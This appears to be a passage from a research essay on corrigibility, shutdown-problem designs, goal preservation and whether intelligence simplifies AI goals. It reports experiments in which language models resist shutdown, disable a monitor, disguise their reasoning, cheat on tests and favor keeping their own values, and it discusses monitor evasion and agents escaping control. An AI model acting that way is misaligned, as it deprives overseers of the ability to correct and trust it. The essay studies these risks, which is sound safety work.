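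The Second and Third Theorems assume completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People's preferences often have gaps. Someone who can't choose between two careers usually still can't after one employer offers $100 more, though the extra money would break an exact tie. Thornley (2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. He proves that, under further conditions, these agents maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

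Suppose a fact-finding agent can start work at once or spend an hour blocking its button.

| Plan | Facts in a short life | Facts in a long life | Chance of a long life | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start work | 5 | 10 | 10% | 5.5 |
| Block the button | 4 | 9 | 90% | 8.5 |

An ordinary maximizer blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares 5 with 4 and 10 with 9, so it starts work.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents towards this pattern in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, using a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing to run for the same length of time. The agent learns to vary the length at random and to do well at whichever length it gets. In small grid worlds, the trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

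### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that these agents give up too much. If an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or delay its shutdown and collect 100, an ordinary agent takes the 100. An agent that chooses between the two lengths at random averages 50.5 coins. Cullen and colleagues still give it a perfect usefulness score, because they compare its result at each length only with the best result possible at that length. They acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The loss has no upper limit, but it comes entirely from rewards that the agent could get only by delaying its shutdown. Thorstad objects that lasting longer is often the right thing for an agent to do.

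He also doubts that Thornley's First Theorem shows that catastrophes would be hard to stop, because the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying the request and ignoring it. Similarly, a dog may want to eat something it finds in the street, but drop it when its owner tells it to.

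Thornley partly answers this in his 2024 paper. Tampering is a complicated concept, and he doubts that trainers could be confident that an agent's dislike of it was general and strong enough. Thorstad responds that agents need such a specific dislike only if they would otherwise ignore emphatic warnings of catastrophe, which nobody has shown. However, the off-switch games limit Thorstad's point about evidence. If an agent already knows everything the human knows, the human's request gives it no new information, so its only reason to obey would be respect for the human's wishes.

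Experiments on language models are consistent with both views. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models that asking for the next math problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 kept working in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut that rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the resistance, though the tasks involved no serious harm.

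### Ranking correction above the task

An agent can have ordinary preferences about its task if obeying a shutdown command always comes first. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that evading a command must count as infinitely worse than obeying it, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for the evasion. Like Thorstad, they make the preference conditional on a command, because the human wants the agent to shut down only when told to.

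Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gets a similar ranking from finite numbers. His agent has five utility functions, which reward deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task, in descending order of weight. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the deference score from 1 to −1, which takes 20 off the weighted total. The most the agent could gain from truthfulness, low impact and the task together is 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, so it waits if waiting leaves the switch working. A large enough penalty acts as a hard constraint because everything else has an upper limit.

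In the one-round game, this agent asks for approval every time. In the file-deletion example, asking lowers the payoff by 0.75 on average if the agent can't tell the human what it knows. Nayebi's version of the game lets the agent send messages, so asking may not lower the payoff there, but somebody still has to approve every action.

His guarantee for longer tasks holds only if the safety margins between the weights exceed everything the agent could gain or lose in later rounds. By his definitions, this is possible only if the agent values each round less than a ninth as much as the one before, so the theorem covers only very short-sighted agents. The theorem also allows for small errors in what the agent has learned, but its bound on the chance of a violation is more than 400 million times higher for ten rounds than for one. This increase comes from the effect of discounting that Tětek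 and colleagues found in self-modifying agents.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from a given goal and builds a version of it that accepts updates. The designers first let the agent refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort on blocking one. They then reward each action by how well the original goal would do if the agent took that action *and refused all updates*, and add a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting them:

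$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot[i=1]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $Q_G$ is expected success by the original goal, $a_0$ is an action combined with refusing the goal change, and $a_1$ is the same action combined with accepting it. The agent values only its next reward, so it has no reason to prefer one later goal over another.

Suppose a robot is heading for a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. It can go straight to the target or first press a button that blocks such requests. The following example values use $\delta=0.1$.

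| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept updates | 6 | 10.1 |
| Block requests first, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Block requests first, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now goes straight to the target and shuts down if anyone asks. The arm that presses a button after tails would gain it nothing, because its reward is calculated as if it refused the shutdown, in which case the coin is still worth 5.

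Hudson proves that, until the first update request, the transformed agent does as well by the original goal as the original agent would. The proof assumes that the original goal is indifferent to which goal the agent has, and that outcomes depend on the agent's actions, not on the goal behind them. It also assumes that every way of blocking updates, apart from refusing them, would leave the agent worse off. Hudson concedes that an agent may still prevent its shutdown as a side effect of doing something useful, as the baking robot did when it left out the stop circuit.

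Hudson says that, by comparison, Thornley's proposal can reduce performance and treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. In the fact-finding example, a long life would count just as much whether its probability was one in a million or 10 percent.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time. With the transformed goal in their instructions, the rate fell to 1 percent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 percent to 0.1 percent. The models had become easier to correct, but they still cheated in about 92 percent of cases.

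To cover successors, Hudson adds a penalty for creating any agent that isn't corrigible, and makes the penalty larger than anything the original agent could gain by creating one. This assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson again proves that performance doesn't fall, but measures performance by a goal that already includes the penalty, so turning down a highly capable successor because it isn't corrigible doesn't count as a loss.

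### Preserving corrigibility itself

A corrigible agent can give up its goal, but it still faces the problem of goal preservation because it has to keep its corrigibility through every upgrade. A successor without it could resist all later corrections. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore includes the requirement that the AI should want to keep the switch and its effect even when it can modify itself.

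| Design | What every successor has to keep | What the agent forgoes |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The compensation for a press | Nothing, so it won't pay to keep successors obedient |
| Preferences only between lives of equal length | The gaps in its preferences | Gains that depend on lasting longer |
| Ranked utility functions | All five functions and their order | Acting without approval |
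| Corrigibility transformation | Rewards that assume refusal, and the penalty on incorrigible successors | Capable successors that aren't corrigible |

Everitt and colleagues' theorem implies that a realistic agent will protect its successors' obedience, as it would any other goal, if designers give that obedience enough weight in its utility function. Utility indifference fails because it gives the successors' obedience no weight.

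Agents that accept changes to their goals also face the earlier difficulties. Soares and colleagues point out that "shutting down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since stopping the machinery at once might endanger people nearby. If the agent changes its ontology, it has to carry that definition over. It also has to check its successors, but Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

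Designers also have to decide how much capability the agent should give up for its corrigibility. Suppose an upgrade would triple what the agent can achieve, and its corrigibility would survive with a probability of 0.99. An indifferent agent would accept the upgrade even if that probability were 0.01, while an agent that ranked corrigibility above everything else would refuse it even at 0.9999. Soares and colleagues reject giving preservation absolute priority, because such an agent might use its resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. To build an agent between these extremes, the designers need a weight for trading capability against corrigibility, like the missing $\lambda$ for Ngo's values.

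Corrigibility differs from an ordinary goal in that the people in charge can remove it. Hudson's agent accepts any new goal that arrives through a channel its designers have designated, even one that would make it resist later changes. It does not have to accept goals from anyone else. In one of Hudson's experiments, the intended behavior includes disabling a shutdown signal from a channel that the designers did not designate. If the designers gave control of the designated channel to the wrong people, the agent may resist everyone who tries to correct the mistake.

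## Whether greater intelligence simplifies goals

Ngo wants ideal agents to conserve their goals partly because he expects learning to push goals towards simplicity. If learning changes only beliefs, as it does in AIXI, this reason for conserving them does not apply. Several readers of his 2024 posts doubted that learning has this effect on goals, and much of the argument was about what it means for a goal to be simple.

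### A shorter description of the same goal

One reader imagined a limited AI that must choose a number from 1 to 10 and wants to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The AI becomes more intelligent and learns the concept of an even number, so it can describe its goal as "choose an even number". This description is shorter than the list, but the AI still wants the same five numbers. The reader concluded that the AI's concepts had improved and its goal had stayed the same.

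A goal can be simple in two senses. It can have a short description in the agent's own concepts, or in a language that stays fixed while the agent learns. Suppose an AI whose goal is to choose even numbers first stores a yes or a no for each of ten numbers, which takes 10 bits. If it later has eight concepts for sets of numbers, one of which is "even", it can pick out that concept with 3 bits and save 7. In a fixed language, the goal is no simpler than before, because the shortest program that reproduces the AI's choices hasn't changed. A goal can become simpler in this second sense only if the agent would choose differently in at least one case.

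The new description may still lead to new choices later. The example favors the objection partly because the AI never has to consider a number above 10. If somebody adds the numbers 11 to 20, the old list doesn't cover them, but an AI that wants an even number will accept 14. Another reader made a similar point about compression in general, which preserves the structure of past data but only loosely constrains future data.

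A different objection was that more intelligent creatures seem to have more complex goals. A dog's goals are more complex than a paramecium's, and a person's are more complex than a dog's. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand. A more intelligent mind may represent each thing more compactly but still need more space overall, because it represents many more things.

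These examples compare different creatures, though, while Ngo's claim is about one agent becoming more intelligent. They also mix final goals with subgoals. All of Tao's mathematical aims, for example, might serve a simple love of solving problems, which would fit Ngo's revised argument. The reader who gave the even-numbers example offered a closer comparison, saying that growing wiser had always deepened their appreciation of how complex their values were. Ngo said that his own brain often tries very hard to simplify his moral goals, but neither of these personal reports is strong evidence.

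### The edge of a flat earth

Ngo answered the even-numbers example with the case of a person who believes the earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. If this person learned modern physics and geography, then to keep exactly the same goal they would have to describe a world in which the earth has an edge, so the known laws of physics are wrong, the photographs from space are fake and governments are running a huge conspiracy. Like the medieval believer, they would have to maintain their old picture of the world alongside the new one.

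Ngo expects that whatever pushes an agent to simplify its ontology will also push it away from such a construction. The would-be explorer might decide to go into space, travel to the poles or expand human knowledge. Many different old goals could turn into "go into space", so the original goal couldn't be recovered from the new one. The reader accepted that a translation might merge some goals, but still expected the new goal to differ only slightly from the original.

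The reader is right about goals whose concepts survive the change. "Even number" is one such concept, and temperature is another if natural latents work as Wentworth and Lorell hope. Ngo is right that a goal about something that doesn't exist has no translation that is both short and faithful. The greenhouse agent's goal about air falls between these cases, because what happens to it depends on how much weight the agent puts on a short description.

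The two sides disagree mainly about that weight. The flat-earth example shows that keeping some goals takes a long description, but an agent with a separate utility function could store that description and predict the world just as well. Ngo, who doubts that goals and beliefs are separate in a real mind, expects the pressure for short descriptions to act on both.

The example also gives little support to the squiggle-maximizer argument, since space travel and exploration are ordinary human aims. One commenter who defends that scenario guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. The commenter also would not be shocked if AIs' goals turned out far more complicated than human ones, because training might create preferences much faster than evolution did and some of those preferences might survive reflection.

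### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

The reader also appealed to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in 2012 and which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can be very good at these and still want something that philosophers would call irrational. Bostrom's example is Derek Parfit's imaginary man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to a mild ache on a Wednesday.

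Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis and uses AIXI as a theoretical example of a superintelligent agent that can have essentially any goal.

Ngo replied that the thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely. If goals were statistically independent of intelligence, superintelligences would be as likely as humans to have goals about souls or phlogiston. The thesis therefore rules out the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, but not a strong tendency towards simple ones. Bostrom notes that it also doesn't imply that builders could easily give a superintelligence the goal they want.

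A stronger version would count against Ngo. In this version, which Yudkowsky formulated, it is no harder for an intelligent agent to exist with a given goal than the difficulty of pursuing that goal already implies. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay by the researcher Jessica Taylor, interprets this in terms of program length:

$$K(\text{agent})\approx K(\text{intelligence})+K(\text{goal})$$

Taylor thinks this is false because a goal can reuse concepts that the mind already contains. Suppose the intelligence takes 1,000 bits and the goal takes 50 bits on its own, but 30 of those bits describe concepts the mind needs anyway. The whole agent then takes 1,020 bits. Under a simplicity prior, it is about a billion ($2^{30}$) times more likely than the formula implies. The goals that benefit from this overlap change as the mind's concepts change.

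Taylor adds that thinking tends to reveal symmetries. Someone may want to go on being made of the same atoms, then learn that physics doesn't distinguish between identical arrangements of atoms, and stop caring which ones they have. That person would make different choices afterwards, so the goal really has become simpler. Taylor observes that people who have thought more about such questions are more likely to accept such conclusions. But people who like tidy theories may also be more likely to take up the questions.

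Taylor also rejects the opposite extreme, that all goals converge as intelligence increases, because the theory of rational choice lets an ideal agent have any utility function. Taylor holds that an agent's values change with its intelligence, but that intelligence doesn't fully determine them.

### Consistency in trained models

A neural network has no separate place for a utility function, and one training procedure shapes everything in it. *Value systematization* compares the simplification of values to "grokking", in which a network that already fits its training data suddenly generalizes much better after much more training. The usual explanation for grokking is that training favors simple solutions. Ngo also sees forces against simplification, since each training step changes a network only slightly and developers may deliberately make models conservative for the sake of reliability.

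In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, repeated each question with the order reversed, and counted the answers.

To turn the answers into utilities, they gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and looked for the values that best matched

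$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 percent of the time.

These utilities fitted larger models better. Larger models were also more decisive, and in the largest ones fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a preference cycle. When the researchers asked open questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Different models' utilities became more alike with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data.

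These results show that the models became more consistent, which is different from having simpler values. A perfectly consistent agent could rank the 500 outcomes in any order, and specifying an arbitrary order takes about 3,770 bits. An agent that ranked them by how many lives each saves would be just as consistent, but a few words would describe its goal.

Later work also questions how far this consistency extends. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the same list and wrote six variations of each, three worse and three better, to form a "ladder". A ladder might describe a city whose air gets cleaner with each step. They compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers moderately clean air to some other outcome should not prefer that same outcome to very clean air.

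When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time. But when they compared the steps with an unrelated outcome, their preference for the ladder rose without a dip in only 59.5 percent of cases. Larger models did not reliably do better. With reasoning switched off, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models passed 25 percent of these tests, the middle one 54 percent and the largest 41 percent. Reasoning raised these scores to 58, 74 and 59 percent, but it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5.

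The test is strict in that one small dip counts as a failure, even though most of the curves rose overall. It is also lenient, because a model that gives the same answer at every step passes, and the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, had notably flat curves. The gains from reasoning come closest to what Ngo expects, since they suggest that thinking makes a model's values more orderly, but they don't show that the model has fewer or broader values.

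Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether such preferences motivate anything. They repeated the utility measurements on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as competitions, in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. Judges compared entries written for an outcome the model ranked high with entries for one it ranked low.

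The judges preferred the entry written for the favored outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 77 percent of comparisons, so the models were able to do better work. Clearly harmful outcomes also made the work worse. So a model can give orderly answers about what it prefers without working harder to get it. If the same is true of preferences about its own values, a model might say it wants to keep them but do nothing to protect them.

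### Whether models want to keep their values

Mazeika and colleagues also measured models' attitudes to changes in their own values, as far as their answers reveal them. Suppose a model gives curing a disease a utility of 2 and receiving a parrot a utility of 0.5. The researchers would describe a future in which the model preferred the parrot, and ask it to compare that future with other outcomes. The severity of this reversal is the difference between the two utilities, 1.5. They then calculated the correlation between the severity of the reversals and how strongly the model favored those futures. A lower correlation means the model is more averse to large changes.

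The correlation fell as models became larger, so the larger models were less willing to have their values changed. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the models actively resist such changes. Larger models might also look more protective partly because their answers are more consistent, since a model whose answers are mostly noise will have a correlation near zero.

The setting also affects models' preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models similar questions, either directly or as part of a task such as writing a news article or Reddit post. The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other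 was about 2.5 times as high in one setting as in another.

One of those outcomes was preventing a change to an AI's values. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked this above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a script for a video blog, and in none in the other settings. A single measurement of a model's preference for keeping its values may therefore reflect the task as much as the model.

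Further training can change these attitudes too. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, started with models that had safety training based on a general set of principles. They then trained some copies to follow the principles of an independent, virtuous agent and others to follow those of an agent subordinate to humans. The more training the "virtuous" copies received, the more they endorsed and displayed attitudes such as wanting freedom from constant monitoring. The subordinate copies became the least inclined to endorse or display such attitudes, but were the easiest to misuse.

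The earlier safety training evidently did not make the models' attitudes to oversight permanent. But the models could not refuse the later training, so the experiment shows what a trainer can do to a model's values without showing what the model would accept if it had a choice. In other experiments, some models have acted to protect their current values when they expected training to change them.

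### How to test for systematization

None of these studies measures whether a model has replaced several values with a simpler one. To find out, researchers would have to give a model known values, make it more capable without rewarding any change in those values, and see whether its choices changed.

Suppose researchers train a model to manage a simulated nature reserve and reward it for protecting bees, frogs and owls. They then train one copy further on biology and logic, and another for just as long on something unrelated, such as translation. During this further training, neither copy receives any reward for its decisions about the reserve. They could then present both copies with two new situations.

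| The model's goal afterwards | Does it protect bats, which it was never rewarded for protecting? | Does it accept a plan that wipes out the owls but greatly helps wildlife overall? |
|---|---|---|
| Bees, frogs and owls, as before | No | No |
| The same three, with bats and others added | Yes | No |
| Wildlife as a whole | Yes | Yes |

All three models could be perfectly consistent, so neither counting cycles nor running a ladder test would distinguish them. Only the third has systematized its values in the strong sense, where a broad value overrides the values it developed from.

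The owl example also helps to rule out another explanation, that a model protects other animals only as a means to a narrower goal. In an exchange with Ngo, a reader described an agent that cares about just two people, Alice and Bob, and works to improve the whole economy because that helps them. It seems to care about everyone until it faces a plan that is good for everyone except Alice and Bob. In the same way, a model might protect bats only because a healthy reserve is good for owls, and it would then reject a plan that was good for the other animals but bad for owls.

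The researchers could also measure how simple the model's choices are by finding the shortest way to describe them in a fixed language, using rules and a list of exceptions. Suppose that describing 100 choices made before the extra training takes three rules of 10 bits each and 12 exceptions of 7 bits each, for a total of 114 bits. After the training, one rule and five exceptions would total 45 bits, while three rules and two exceptions would total 44. In the second case the model would have kept its three values and merely followed them more consistently, so the researchers need to look at the number of rules as well as the total.

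Since stated preferences may not guide behavior, the choices should have effects in the simulation, and the researchers should repeat the test in several settings. They should also test models of different sizes, because Ngo's argument implies that more capable models will adopt the broader goal more often. To test for conservatism, they could tell some copies how the extra training is likely to affect their values and let them decline it. If capable models usually systematized their values when they couldn't decline the training, and usually declined it when they could, that would be evidence for both pressures Ngo describes.

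## What each agent gives up to keep its goals

We can compare agents that protect their goals by offering them all the same upgrade. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 10 units of whatever it values without the upgrade, and 30 with it if its goal survives. The goal survives with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the successor achieves nothing that the agent now values.

Suppose an agent would get 10 units of utility without an upgrade, and with it 30 if its goal survives and 0 if it doesn't. If the goal would survive with a probability of 0.9, the upgrade is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 expected units, so an agent that maximizes expected utility accepts it. An agent with a hard constraint that its goal must survive any upgrade with a probability of at least 0.99 refuses and forgoes 17 expected units. If the probability is only 0.3, the upgrade is worth 9 and both agents refuse. Someone who observed only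 the second case couldn't tell whether an agent refused because of a constraint or because it was maximizing expected utility.

An agent with a penalty for losing its goal may accept or refuse the first offer. Suppose it counts that loss as a harm of $c$ units, on top of what the successor fails to achieve. The upgrade then scores $27 - 0.1c$, so the agent accepts if $c$ is below 170, which is 17 times what it now expects to achieve.

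### How each agent answers

AIXI's formula cannot represent the offer as it stands, because it assumes the agent's actions affect only its surroundings. AIXI already plans perfectly, so the upgrade would have to improve something else, such as the machines that carry out its choices. If its hypotheses cover only what the better machines can do, it values the upgrade at 30 and accepts both offers, although the second is really worth 9. To value them at 27 and 9, it needs hypotheses in which its reward stops after a failed upgrade. It might learn these from similar accidents. Everitt and colleagues also count accidents as self-modification, as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer.

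A proof-based agent can accept a gamble. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, the Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite increases its *expected* utility, but not that its goal will survive. If its axioms include the probability of 0.9, it can prove that 27 is more than 10, and it accepts unless it would do better by searching further. If its axioms don't settle the probability, it refuses a good bet. A stricter agent might change itself only after proving that its goal will survive. No such proof exists when there is a real chance of failure, so this agent refuses both offers.

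Whether the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter accepts the first offer depends on how its world-models represent the risk. If it has a single model, in which upgrades fail at random one time in ten, the worst case is that model's average of 27, so the agent accepts. It might instead have two models, one with probability 0.9 in which this upgrade certainly works, and one in which it certainly fails. If $\beta$ is 0.85, the first model's probability is high enough that the agent ignores the second model and accepts. If $\beta$ is 0.95, it has to consider both models, so the worst case is 0 and it refuses. The agent refuses the second offer in all these cases.

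The agent's refusal need not be final, because it may hand the decision to its mentor. Suppose that 30 units count as 0.9 and 10 units as 0.3 on the agent's scale from 0 to 1, and that the agent is sure its mentor would accept. With $\beta$ at 0.95 and a random amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent asks its mentor with a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 in each round. If the offer stays open, the agent will ask after about four rounds on average. But if nobody has ever upgraded such an agent, one that is pessimistic enough will also consider a model in which all reward stops at the first upgrade, and will then refuse the offer however high the stated probability of success.

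*Coalitional agency* doesn't supply a decision rule, so we have to add one to determine whether the coalition would accept the upgrade. Suppose the coalition has two goals, each with an expected value of 5 units, and chooses the option with the highest product of the two expected values. If the upgrade triples both values and each goal has a 0.9 probability of surviving it, each expected value becomes 13.5. The product rises from 25 to about 182, so the coalition accepts. At a survival probability of 0.3, each expected value is 4.5 and the product falls to about 20, so the coalition refuses. The maximizer makes the same choice in both cases.

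The coalition can differ from the maximizer when one goal bears most of the risk. Suppose the upgrade is still worth 27 in total, with 26.5 going to the newer goal and 0.5 to the older one. The product is then about 13, so the coalition refuses and gives up a gain of 17 units. If the split is 25 and 2, the product is 50 and the coalition accepts, although the older goal loses more than half of what it had. If each goal had a veto, the older one would block this upgrade too, unless a binding commitment transferred to it at least 3 of the newer goal's 25 units.

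Ngo expects such deals to become easier, because a more intelligent agent can find more bargains that benefit all its goals. But a coalition may also lose capability even when nobody is offering it an upgrade. *Coalitional agency* borrows the economist Robin Hanson's idea of organizational rot, in which an organization decays as its parts stop being separate. Ngo thinks letting many subagents weigh in on each decision causes this. He suggests giving each subagent a clear area of responsibility, or reorganizing them from time to time, though subagents may not trust a reorganization that comes from above.

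Hudson's corrigible agent preserves its willingness to accept changes, so whether it accepts an upgrade depends on where the upgrade comes from. If its designers send the upgrade through the designated channel, the agent accepts both offers, including the one that lowers its expected achievement from 10 to 9.

If preparing for the upgrade uses up 1 unit, whether the agent prepares depends on how its reward is calculated. The basic version is calculated as if the agent will refuse every update, so preparing is worth only 9 and the agent doesn't do it. Hudson recognizes that an update may change an agent's capabilities along with its goal, and suggests rewarding each action by the better of accepting and refusing. Preparing for the first offer is then worth 26, so the agent does it, but it still doesn't prepare for the second. If the upgrade is one of the actions known to create an incorrigible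 successor, the version of the agent that covers successors refuses it, because the penalty exceeds any possible gain.

| Agent | What it preserves | Constraint or penalty | Accepts at 0.9 / at 0.3 | Expected gain forgone at 0.9 | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximizer | Its goal, when that pays | Neither | Yes / no | 0 | Loses its goal after a series of good bets |
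| Agent with a hard constraint | Its goal | Constraint | No / no | 17 | Turns down very good bets |
| AIXI | Nothing deliberately | Neither | Yes / yes, unless it has learned of the risk | 0 | Overlooks changes to itself |
| Gödel machine | Expected success by its current goal | Constraint (proof of benefit) | Yes / no if its axioms give the probability, otherwise no / no | 0 or 17 | Misses improvements it can't prove |
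| Pessimistic agent | Precedent | Acts like a constraint when $\beta$ is high | Depends on $\beta$ and its models / no | 0 or 17, less if the mentor accepts | Refuses harmless novelties |
| Coalition | Each goal's influence | Penalty under the product rule, constraint under vetoes | Depends on the bargaining rule | 0 to 17 | Later goals break the bargain |
| Corrigible agent | Its acceptance of updates | Bonus for accepting, prohibitive penalty for incorrigible successors | Yes / yes, if its designers send the upgrade | 0, or 17 if the successor would be incorrigible | The wrong people control the channel |

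### Growing more slowly than a rival

An agent that refuses one upgrade keeps the resources it has, but repeated refusals can do more harm if a rival accepts. Suppose both agents start with 10 units of resources. The cautious agent adopts only upgrades it is sure of and grows by 20 percent a year. The rival accepts riskier ones and grows by 50 percent a year, with a 10 percent chance each year of losing its original goal. If that happens, its successor keeps all its resources and continues to grow.

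| Year | Cautious agent | Rival | Cautious agent's share | Chance that the rival still has its original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 25 | 76 | 25% | 59% |
| 10 | 62 | 577 | 10% | 35% |
| 20 | 383 | 33,253 | 1% | 12% |

Judged by its original goal, the rival is making a good bet. After 20 years, the expected number of its units working for that goal is about 4,000, more than ten times what the cautious agent has. But there is an 88 percent chance that none of the rival's units are working for it. This hardly matters to the cautious agent, which faces a rival with 33,253 units either way.

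The cautious agent has still grown 38-fold, so if it needs only its own resources and nobody can take them, it loses nothing by falling behind. Its share matters when resources are scarce. If there were nothing left to acquire after year 10, it would have only a tenth of the total. To match the rival in that year, it would have needed to start with about nine times as much.

### Whether a good strategy is open to everyone

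Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers the assumption that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would gain them similar influence. If it holds, an agent's goal makes little difference to this kind of race. Christiano intended the assumption as a premise for other arguments, and he discusses several ways it could fail.

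If the assumption holds, a complicated goal doesn't put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that wants people to flourish can gather resources just as a squiggle maximizer would, then use them differently. But this doesn't help an agent with a hard constraint on changes to its goal. The rival grows quickly because it accepts upgrades that may change its goal, and the cautious agent can't do the same without giving up the constraint.

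The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a similar problem for corrigible AI. If an AI defers to its user's short-term preferences, it also defers to the user's mistakes. For example, a user who doesn't understand a rival's complicated strategy can't tell the AI to copy it. Christiano answered that he meant broad preferences, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", not an instruction to start a car company. Dai replied that Christiano's earlier proposals described much narrower preferences. He suspected that "short-term preferences" had a narrow meaning in arguments about safety and a broad one in arguments about competitiveness.

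Christiano said that those proposals were steps in training, and that the finished AI would learn from an even smarter AI that knew which resources were worth having. He used "preferences" to mean what the user would want after reflection. He also said that if a well-calibrated AI with a good enough understanding of people decided not to be corrigible, we should expect it to be right on average. If so, deferring to people would not necessarily slow the AI down, but people would have to trust its judgment about what they would want.

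Some goals might have a lasting advantage even if every agent could use the same upgrades. A rival that wants only to spread can burn most of a region's resources to reach the next region slightly sooner, but an agent that wants to use those resources for something else won't do this. If defending territory is easier than attacking it, the slower agent loses less, because it can at least keep what it already has.

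### Selection among agents

Goal preservation could also become rare without any agent deciding to give it up. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection applies to any population whose members vary, whose later members resemble earlier ones, and in which some variants spread faster than others. He expects AIs to meet all three conditions. An AI whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it will usually do better. Hendrycks therefore expects the systems least constrained by their original programmers to improve fastest and drift furthest from their intended nature. AI generations might also take minutes, compared with decades for humans.

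Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ measures the trait, $w$ is the factor by which its holder grows, and the bars mark averages. The left-hand term is selection, which depends on whether agents with the trait grow faster than others. The right-hand term is drift, which depends on how much successors differ from their predecessors.

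In the example above, let $z$ be 1 for the cautious agent and 0 for its rival. In the first year the selection term is −0.075/1.35, so the cautious agent's share falls from 50 to 44.4 percent. An agent that preserves its goal and its caution perfectly contributes nothing to the drift term, but this doesn't change the selection term, so its goal guides a shrinking part of the world.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich doubt that AI development works like this. They point out that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more, and they compare AI development to domesticating animals, where breeders can select for obedience. They agree that AIs that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be dangerous. In the Price equation, a breeder works by changing $w$. If buyers preferred AIs with stable goals, such AIs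 might spread faster even if they were less capable.

Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary and two other institutions took a less hopeful view in April 2026. They warned that AI systems able to evolve may soon emerge, and that selection would probably favor greater cognitive capacity, which could weaken human control. Boudry has since published a commentary on their paper, to which they replied, as Boudry reports in *What Does AI Want?*

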